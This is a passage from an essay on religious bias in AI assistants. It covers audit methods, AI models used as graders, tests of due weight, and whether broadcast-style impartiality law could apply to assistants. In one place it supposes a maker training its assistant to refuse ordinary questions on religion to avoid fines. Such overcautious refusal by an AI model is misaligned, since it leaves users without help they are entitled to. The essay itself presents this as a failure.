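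The test shows that answers have changed, but not in which direction or why. An ordinary update that made replies shorter might also trigger it, so somebody would have to read the answers. Even if the assistant never changed, an auditor who tested it every month at the 0.05 level would have about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A stricter threshold would lower that chance but miss more of the smaller changes.

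The method also can't detect a slant that was there from the start. If the owner of a bereavement app quietly added instructions in the app's second year to promote his church, the method would catch the change, but it would miss the same instructions if they were there at launch. Where the instructions were added later, it would be much better than waiting for a complaint, since a grieving user has no earlier answers to compare with the ones she gets.

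### Who should do the scoring

Most of these results depend on one language model scoring the answers of others. This is cheap enough to do for thousands of answers, and comparisons with human raters are fairly reassuring. Six people scored 28 of the conversion answers, and their agreement with GPT 5.4 was high (0.90, where 1 is perfect). GPT 5.4's score was within a point of the human average 88% of the time.

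But 28 answers are under 1% of the total, and the raters came from within the research group. Neither the raters nor the judge were blind to the aim of finding bias. The paper is also inconsistent about Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose answers often encouraged people to blend two faiths. It reports that GPT 5.4 scored these answers as more encouraging than the human raters did, then a few lines later reports that it scored them as less encouraging. The printed examples support the first claim. For a Hindu drawn to the Bahá'í faith, GPT 5.4 gave Gemini's answer a 7, while the human average was 5.7.

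Anthropic found that two models agreed on whether a pair of answers was even-handed 92% to 94% of the time, while human graders agreed 85% of the time. This shows that the models are consistent but not that they are right, because models trained on much the same text may share a slant. A model that treats Catholicism as normal and Jehovah's Witnesses as strange won't detect the same slant in an answer it grades.

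Models used as graders can also apply different standards of equal treatment. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Suppose an atheist asks for a speech against religion and gets one, while a Baptist asks for a sermon against atheism and gets a polite paragraph about respecting all views. Grading on tone alone might well pass this pair.

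A model can judge reasonably well whether an answer mentions a particular fact, but it is much less reliable at judging whether the answer is fair to a faith. To assess fairness, people on both sides should read the answers. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study that did this for politics, in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models. Agreement across that divide is more persuasive than agreement between two graders from the same office. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* reports that the company has held feedback sessions with groups across the political spectrum. The company could do the same with religious and non-religious groups.

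The idea for the consortium came from the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, and none of its member institutions represents Jehovah's Witnesses or atheists, the two groups that fared worst in the results. Anyone can check those results by asking the same questions, so this is not a reason to dismiss them.

### What a test of due weight would need

All the paired tests measure equal treatment, while due impartiality requires treatment appropriate to the subject. These standards conflict on settled matters. If a tester asks for the evidence that humans evolved and then for the evidence that they didn't, the two answers shouldn't be equally strong, but an assistant that made them equally strong would get a perfect score despite creating a false balance. Someone therefore has to decide before the test which questions are open.

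Aiming for the middle doesn't solve this. A commenter on *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* asked whether a model in the exact centre of a political chart would be neutral or biased towards centrism. The problem is clearer in religion, because the midpoint between belief and atheism is roughly agnosticism, which is itself one of the 14 positions in the conversion study.

Some researchers have dropped symmetry as the standard. *FaithfulBench* (2026) measures whether an assistant's advice upholds the faith that the user professes. This is closer to the Code, which takes audience expectations into account. It suits a Catholic who wants Catholic advice about her marriage, but less so if she is having doubts and wants to think them through. Accuracy needs a separate test, because an assistant could be equally warm about every religion and still be wrong about one of them far more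 often than the rest. *JaleesBench* (2026) cites a benchmark of Islamic law on which the best model got only 68% of answers right.

A test of due weight would have to compare each answer with what the person asking needs to know. For a lifelong Methodist drawn to Judaism, a checklist might include that conversion usually takes a year or more of study, that some rabbis traditionally discourage applicants at first, and that Orthodox authorities generally don't accept Reform conversions. For a Jew drawn to Methodism, it might instead include that baptism is usually much quicker and that he would still be a Jew under traditional Jewish law.

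An assistant could get full marks for both answers, although a judge using the 1-to-7 scale would probably score the first as more discouraging. The markers could then check separately for things that should be the same in both directions, such as whether the assistant attributes criticism to the people who make it and treats the user's reasons as sincere. They would also need to vary who is asking and continue for several turns, because all the tests of the models' advice described here use a single question from a stranger.

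Writing the checklists would be the hard part. Former Jehovah's Witnesses would want the movement's failed predictions about the end of the world on the list, and many current members would call that an opponent's choice of subject. Ofcom makes similar judgements about programmes, and it publishes its reasons when it finds a breach. If testers published their checklists, Witnesses could at least object to a particular item, which they can't do if all they see is a score of 2 out of 7.

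## Whether the law could require impartiality of assistants

The UK Parliament has required commercial television to be impartial since 1954, but it leaves newspapers free to take sides. A company that publishes how its AI assistant handles questions about belief does so voluntarily. Whether the law could treat assistants like television depends largely on whether the reasons for requiring impartiality of television but not newspapers also apply to assistants.

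### Why broadcasters and not newspapers

The oldest reason for requiring impartiality of broadcasters is that frequencies are scarce. If a country has room for only a few stations, anyone who holds a frequency keeps others off the air, so the state can fairly ask the holder to share it. Assistants don't have this limit, because one company's model doesn't stop another company from running its own. Money is a tighter limit on assistants, and Kuenzler and Schmid (2025), in *Communication Bias in Large Language Models*, worry that a few corporations could come to dominate the market and supply much of what the public knows. The US Supreme Court considered a similar argument about newspapers, which are also expensive to start, in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974). It unanimously struck down a Florida law that gave election candidates a right to reply to attacks in newspapers.

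A second reason is the way television and radio reach people. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights described them as familiar sources of entertainment "in the intimacy of the home", with an immediate and powerful effect. It thought the internet lacked the same "synchronicity or impact", because people choose what they look at there. The High Court adopted this reasoning in *R (Autonomous Non-Profit Organisation TV-Novosti) v The Office of Communications* (2020), usually known as *RT v Ofcom*. RT had complained that newspapers with larger audiences had no duty of impartiality. The court replied that RT could have put the same programmes online without such a duty, and that its decision to broadcast them showed that the internet was no substitute.

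RT averaged 3,400 viewers at any moment, so the court must have been judging the reach of television as a medium, not that of the channel. That reach has since shrunk. Ofcom reported that 75% of people watched broadcast television in an average week in 2023, down from 79% a year earlier. Among those aged 16 to 24, only 48% did. In 2024, 71% of adults got news online and 70% from television and on-demand services.

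Assistants have no synchronicity, since every user gets a different answer at a different time. They do have the intimacy, and a widow who asks an assistant where her dead husband is now confides in it more than she could in any newsreader. The persuasion experiments also suggest that a conversation can change minds, at least on politics. The courts were comparing television with websites and social media, so their reasoning doesn't settle how assistants, which reply to their users, compare with any of these.

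The third reason is that broadcasters hold public licences, and the state can attach conditions to a privilege it grants. This reason is weaker than it sounds, because a satellite channel needs an Ofcom licence even if it uses no scarce British frequency. The licence is now mainly a way to enforce the rules. An assistant's maker needs no permission to operate. Parliament could require a licence, but that would be close to licensing the press, which England stopped doing in 1695.

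The High Court relied most on a fourth reason, the quality of political debate. It quoted the White Paper that preceded the 2003 Act, in which the government wanted broadcasters to be a "counter-weight" to other, often partial, sources of news. RT argued that the average viewer used several sources and would find opposing views elsewhere. The court answered that every viewer takes part in a democracy, not just the average one, and that some people see only media that match their opinions. An impartial programme might be the only place those people encounter another view.

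This reason applies to assistants better than the others do. Someone may read one answer about assisted dying and nothing else, and the answer may lean towards what she already thinks. The court also held that impartiality matters more when viewers can't check the facts, such as who poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, and nobody can check what an assistant says about life after death either.

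But the court defended the duty partly because it was narrow, covering only news and matters of controversy. It also cited Baroness Hale's view in an earlier case that the need for a fair balance was, if anything, stronger in politics than in religion. The argument from debate therefore supports a duty of impartiality on what abortion law should be, but gives little support to one on whether abortion is a sin.

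### The Fairness Doctrine

The United States imposed a duty of this kind on broadcasters for almost forty years. In 1949, three years after the Scott decision, the FCC told stations to cover important public issues and air opposing views on them. A station could provide the balance anywhere in its output. Under a later rule, a station that broadcast an attack on someone's honesty or character while discussing a public issue had to notify that person and offer them time to reply.

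The case that tested all this began on 27 November 1964, when the radio station WGCB in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, carried a 15-minute talk by the evangelist Billy James Hargis, whose *Christian Crusade* series mixed religion with anti-communism. Hargis attacked Fred Cook, a journalist who had written a hostile book about the Republican politician Barry Goldwater. He told listeners that a newspaper had fired Cook for making false charges, and that Cook had then worked for a publication with Communist links. Cook asked for free time to reply, the station refused, and the FCC sided with Cook.

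In *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), all eight justices who took part upheld the FCC's rules. They reasoned that there were far more would-be broadcasters than frequencies, and that the rights of viewers and listeners came before those of station owners. They said the Court could reconsider if experience showed that the rules reduced coverage of public issues.

The rules might have done that because a station that sold a preacher 15 minutes risked having to give away more time to whoever he attacked. The cheapest way to comply was to stop selling time to preachers who attacked people. The duty to cover public issues should have prevented this, but the FCC rarely enforced it. One exception came in 1976, when it told a West Virginia station that it should have covered strip mining.

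People could also use the rules against their political opponents. Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, reported in the 1970s that Democratic Party operatives had organised complaints to make right-wing programmes too expensive for stations to carry. In 1970 the FCC refused to renew the licence of WXUR, a Pennsylvania station run by the fundamentalist minister Carl McIntire, partly for breaking the Fairness Doctrine. An appeals court upheld the refusal in 1972, though the only ground its judges agreed on was that the station had misled the FCC about its programme plans.

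By 1985 the FCC had concluded that the doctrine discouraged stations from covering controversy and that the growth in outlets had removed the need for it. Congress voted to put the doctrine into law in 1987, but President Reagan vetoed the bill, and the FCC dropped the doctrine that August. The personal attack rule lasted until 2000.

The economists Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa tested the FCC's conclusion in 1997 with data on radio formats. The share of AM stations with news and talk formats rose from about 7% in 1987 to about 28% in 1995. Repeal should have reduced that share if the doctrine had been encouraging stations to discuss public issues.

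The timing fits a chilling effect, but other things also changed. Music listeners had been leaving AM for FM's better sound, so AM stations needed something else to broadcast. Satellites had made it cheap to send one talk show to hundreds of stations, and Rush Limbaugh's went national in 1988. A count of formats also can't show whether listeners heard more than one side. In 2007 the Center for American Progress and Free Press, two groups that favoured more regulation, examined 257 news and talk stations belonging to the five largest commercial owners and classed 91% of their weekday talk as conservative. Repeal may well have increased discussion while reducing balance.

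An assistant's maker could respond to a fairness law much as cautious stations did, by avoiding contested subjects. If the law fined it for each unbalanced answer about religion but not for refusing to answer, the maker would train its assistant to refuse, and the assistant would tell a Sikh teenager who asked about marriage to consult a religious leader. A workable law would have to count needless refusals as failures. The FCC attempted this by requiring stations to cover public issues, but it seldom enforced the requirement.

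### What European human rights law would allow

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression but allows states to license broadcasters. A restriction on speech must have a clear basis in law, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary in a democratic society. The European Court has accepted that keeping broadcasters impartial on matters of public interest is a legitimate aim, because it protects the rights of the audience. Most disputes are therefore about whether a particular rule or penalty goes too far.

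The leading case is *NIT v Moldova* (2022), which BAILII publishes in full. NIT was a national television channel that supported the Communist Party, then in opposition. Moldovan law required channels to balance the airtime they gave to different parties. In 2012 the regulator monitored NIT's main news bulletin for five days and found that its coverage of the Communists was positive or neutral and its coverage of the governing alliance mostly negative. The bulletins called the alliance's leaders "bandits" and "swindlers", compared one of them to Hitler, and gave them no chance to respond. After a series of lighter penalties for earlier breaches, the regulator revoked the channel's licence.

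In *NIT S.R.L. v. the Republic of Moldova*, the Court found no violation of Article 10 (Voorhoof, 2022). It distinguished internal pluralism (a range of views within one channel) from external pluralism (a range of views across all channels). States may rely on either or both, and plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other. Nearly all of the 34 countries surveyed for the case required political pluralism of their public broadcasters. Twenty countries or regions also required it of private broadcasters, while 15 did not.

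Two of the Court's reasons would be hard to apply to assistants. Moldova had very few national frequencies at the time, and its strict rule applied in practice only to news bulletins. The dissenting judges thought the Court had paid too little attention to how digital media had changed the case for regulating broadcasters. They also objected that the regulator had decided on the same day it showed NIT's lawyer the monitoring results, and had taken the channel off the air within 24 hours. NIT appeared to be the only national channel that gave prominence to the country's only opposition party.

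A law requiring every assistant to be impartial would also be harder to justify than limits on television. The courts have accepted those limits partly because speakers can use other media. NIT went on publishing online until the end of 2014, and RT was also free to publish online. Under such a law, a Catholic publisher could still print books, but it could not offer an assistant that speaks as a Catholic. Exempting services that openly speak for one faith would solve much of this problem.

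*Murphy v Ireland* (2003) concerned an Irish law that banned religious advertising on radio and television. The regulator had used it to stop a local station from carrying a pastor's advertisement for a video about the evidence for the resurrection. The Court found no violation. It accepted that excluding every religion's advertisements could cause less trouble than letting officials decide which ones to allow. That reasoning can justify a rule that treats all faiths identically, but it also gives reason for caution about any law that would have officials judge how much weight each faith is due.

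### What governments ask now

A general duty of impartiality on American makers of AI assistants would probably conflict with the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the Supreme Court thought that a state could not override a social media platform's choice of posts simply to achieve a better balance of views. It is less clear that an assistant's answers count as anyone's speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that they did.

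The federal government has avoided the problem by setting rules only for the models it buys. President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, tells agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order does not restrict what companies sell to anyone else.

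Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the visibility condition by disclosing documents such as the model's standing instructions. Britain similarly requires broadcasters to identify personal-view programmes, but it also requires them to represent other views, which vendors do not have to do.

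In guidance issued that December, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the White House budget office told agencies to write the principles into new contracts and update their procedures by 11 March 2026. Vendors must supply at least a usage policy, a summary of the model and its test results, resources for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. An agency can ask for more, including the results of the vendor's own paired-prompt tests on political topics. The guidance expires after two years unless the office extends it.

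Agencies have since turned this into contract wording. In June 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, published a revised draft clause for comment. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the draft kept the ban on favouring "ideological dogmas" but dropped diversity, equity and inclusion as the example. A contractor would pay for removing a model only if it had received written notice of the problem and failed to fix it. According to Venable (2026), it would also have to give 30 days' notice of planned material changes, which would help anyone checking for slant that appears after purchase. Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements to support Trump’s ‘truth-seeking’* (2026) reports that on 20 October the Pentagon sent its buyers contract templates and told them that compliance with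 the White House directives was mandatory.

Neither the executive order nor the budget office's guidance mentions religion as a subject on which models must be neutral. Suppose a veterans' hospital buys an assistant that encourages people to become Catholic more readily than to become Muslim. An agency could perhaps call that favouring a dogma, but the order doesn't define "dogma". The ban on building in judgments wouldn't help much, because it covers only what developers do intentionally, and the developer may not have intended this preference.

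European and British law deals with neighbouring problems:

| Law | What it covers | Would it apply to an assistant that favours one religion? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Safety, fundamental rights and discrimination; stricter rules for high-risk systems, including ones intended to influence votes | Only if the slant led to discrimination or another harm the Act covers |
| EU Digital Services Act | Illegal content, and wider risks such as harm to public debate on the largest platforms and search engines | Possibly, if the assistant is part of such a service |
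| UK Communications Act 2003 | Impartiality in television and radio | No |
| UK Online Safety Act 2023 | Mainly illegal content and harm to children, on services that include some assistants | Not for the slant alone |
| UK Equality Act 2010 | Discrimination by service providers, including over religion or lack of it | Possibly, if a user got worse service because of her beliefs |

Kuenzler and Schmid conclude that none of the EU rules they examined were designed with language models' possible effects on people's fundamental worldviews in mind. The Equality Act might help a Jewish user whose assistant refuses to answer questions it answers for Christians. It would do less for Jehovah's Witnesses when an assistant describes them unfairly to an outsider, because the outsider is the one receiving the service.

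### A legal duty

Supporters of a duty can argue that a company shouldn't be free to use such a widely used assistant to push millions of people towards its own opinions, and that Britain has applied such a rule to television for seventy years without ending free debate. A cautious version would cover only the largest general assistants, only on controversial matters, and would let their makers decide how to comply. An independent regulator would enforce it, with a right of appeal and penalties that increased gradually.

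The main objection is that a government would decide which beliefs are respectable. The American order shows that this can happen even in a rule about neutrality. It lists critical race theory, "transgenderism" and systemic racism among the concepts that distort AI, and Trump said when he signed it that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). Some of those concepts deserve criticism, but a president who names one side's ideas as the bias is taking part in the argument. A later president could keep the order and add opposition to same-sex marriage to the list.

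The results could be much worse in other countries. Russia's Supreme Court banned the Jehovah's Witnesses as extremists in 2017, so a Russian official enforcing "due weight" would presumably give their views no weight. Britain has mostly avoided ranking faiths because its impartiality rules cover politics, not doctrine. A duty for assistants would need the same limit. Even then, officials would have to decide when a statement about sin had become a statement about the law, as Ofcom did with Revelation TV's abortion film.

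### Assistants with different outlooks

Competition would spare officials that task. A Catholic assistant, a humanist one and several Muslim ones could each state its position openly, and people could choose among them or consult more than one. Kuenzler and Schmid want competition policy to work alongside the existing European rules, which they think overlook how the market shapes models' output. *NIT v Moldova* gives the idea some legal support, since variety across services can make up for one-sidedness within each.

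Other services don't help people who never use them, which is the objection the High Court made to RT. American talk radio also suggests that a free market can produce plenty of talk without an even spread of opinion. Faith assistants built on the same model may share a lean that none of their owners chose, and a small faith may be unable to afford one.

Competition among assistants also does little for Jehovah's Witnesses when a neighbour asks a general assistant what Witnesses believe, because the neighbour has no reason to look for the Witnesses' own assistant.

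### Published rules and outside audits

Makers could instead publish how their assistants should treat religion and contested values, and let outsiders test whether the assistants comply. They might have a commercial reason to do this. When Ofcom asked in 2007 about the future of the impartiality rules, broadcasters and others in the industry overwhelmingly wanted to keep them, partly because the rules made broadcasters more credible. Channel 4 expected a licence to become a valuable sign of trustworthiness as news sources multiplied. An independent audit could likewise become a sign that an assistant is trustworthy.

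The weakness is that a maker can choose an easy test, or stop testing when the results are bad. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, finds this problem even in the American government's purchasing rules. Vendors evaluate themselves and decide how much detail to disclose, and users' complaints generally go only to the vendor. Most of the leading makers already had contracts, which agencies need to amend only where practicable. Hickok, who runs an advocacy group on AI policy, also points out that xAI's document describing Grok 4.1 did not contain the word "bias". She wants independent evaluations and a public system for reporting problems.

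Without defining a fair answer, the law could require the maker of a large assistant to publish its rules on how the assistant discusses belief, let independent testers examine the assistant, and release their results, much as a listed company has to publish audited accounts. Consumer law already provides some backing, since a company that advertises its assistant as neutral when it knows otherwise may be misleading its customers.

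An auditor would still have to judge whether an answer about the Jehovah's Witnesses was fair, and might judge badly. But an auditor can't fine anyone or shut down a service, and if the law gave other testers the same access, the Witnesses could commission their own audit. For religious doctrine, that makes a duty to publish and submit to testing easier to defend than a duty to be impartial. The case for requiring impartiality is stronger on questions such as assisted dying, where voters need to hear both sides, provided that the regulator is independent of the government whose policies people are asking about.
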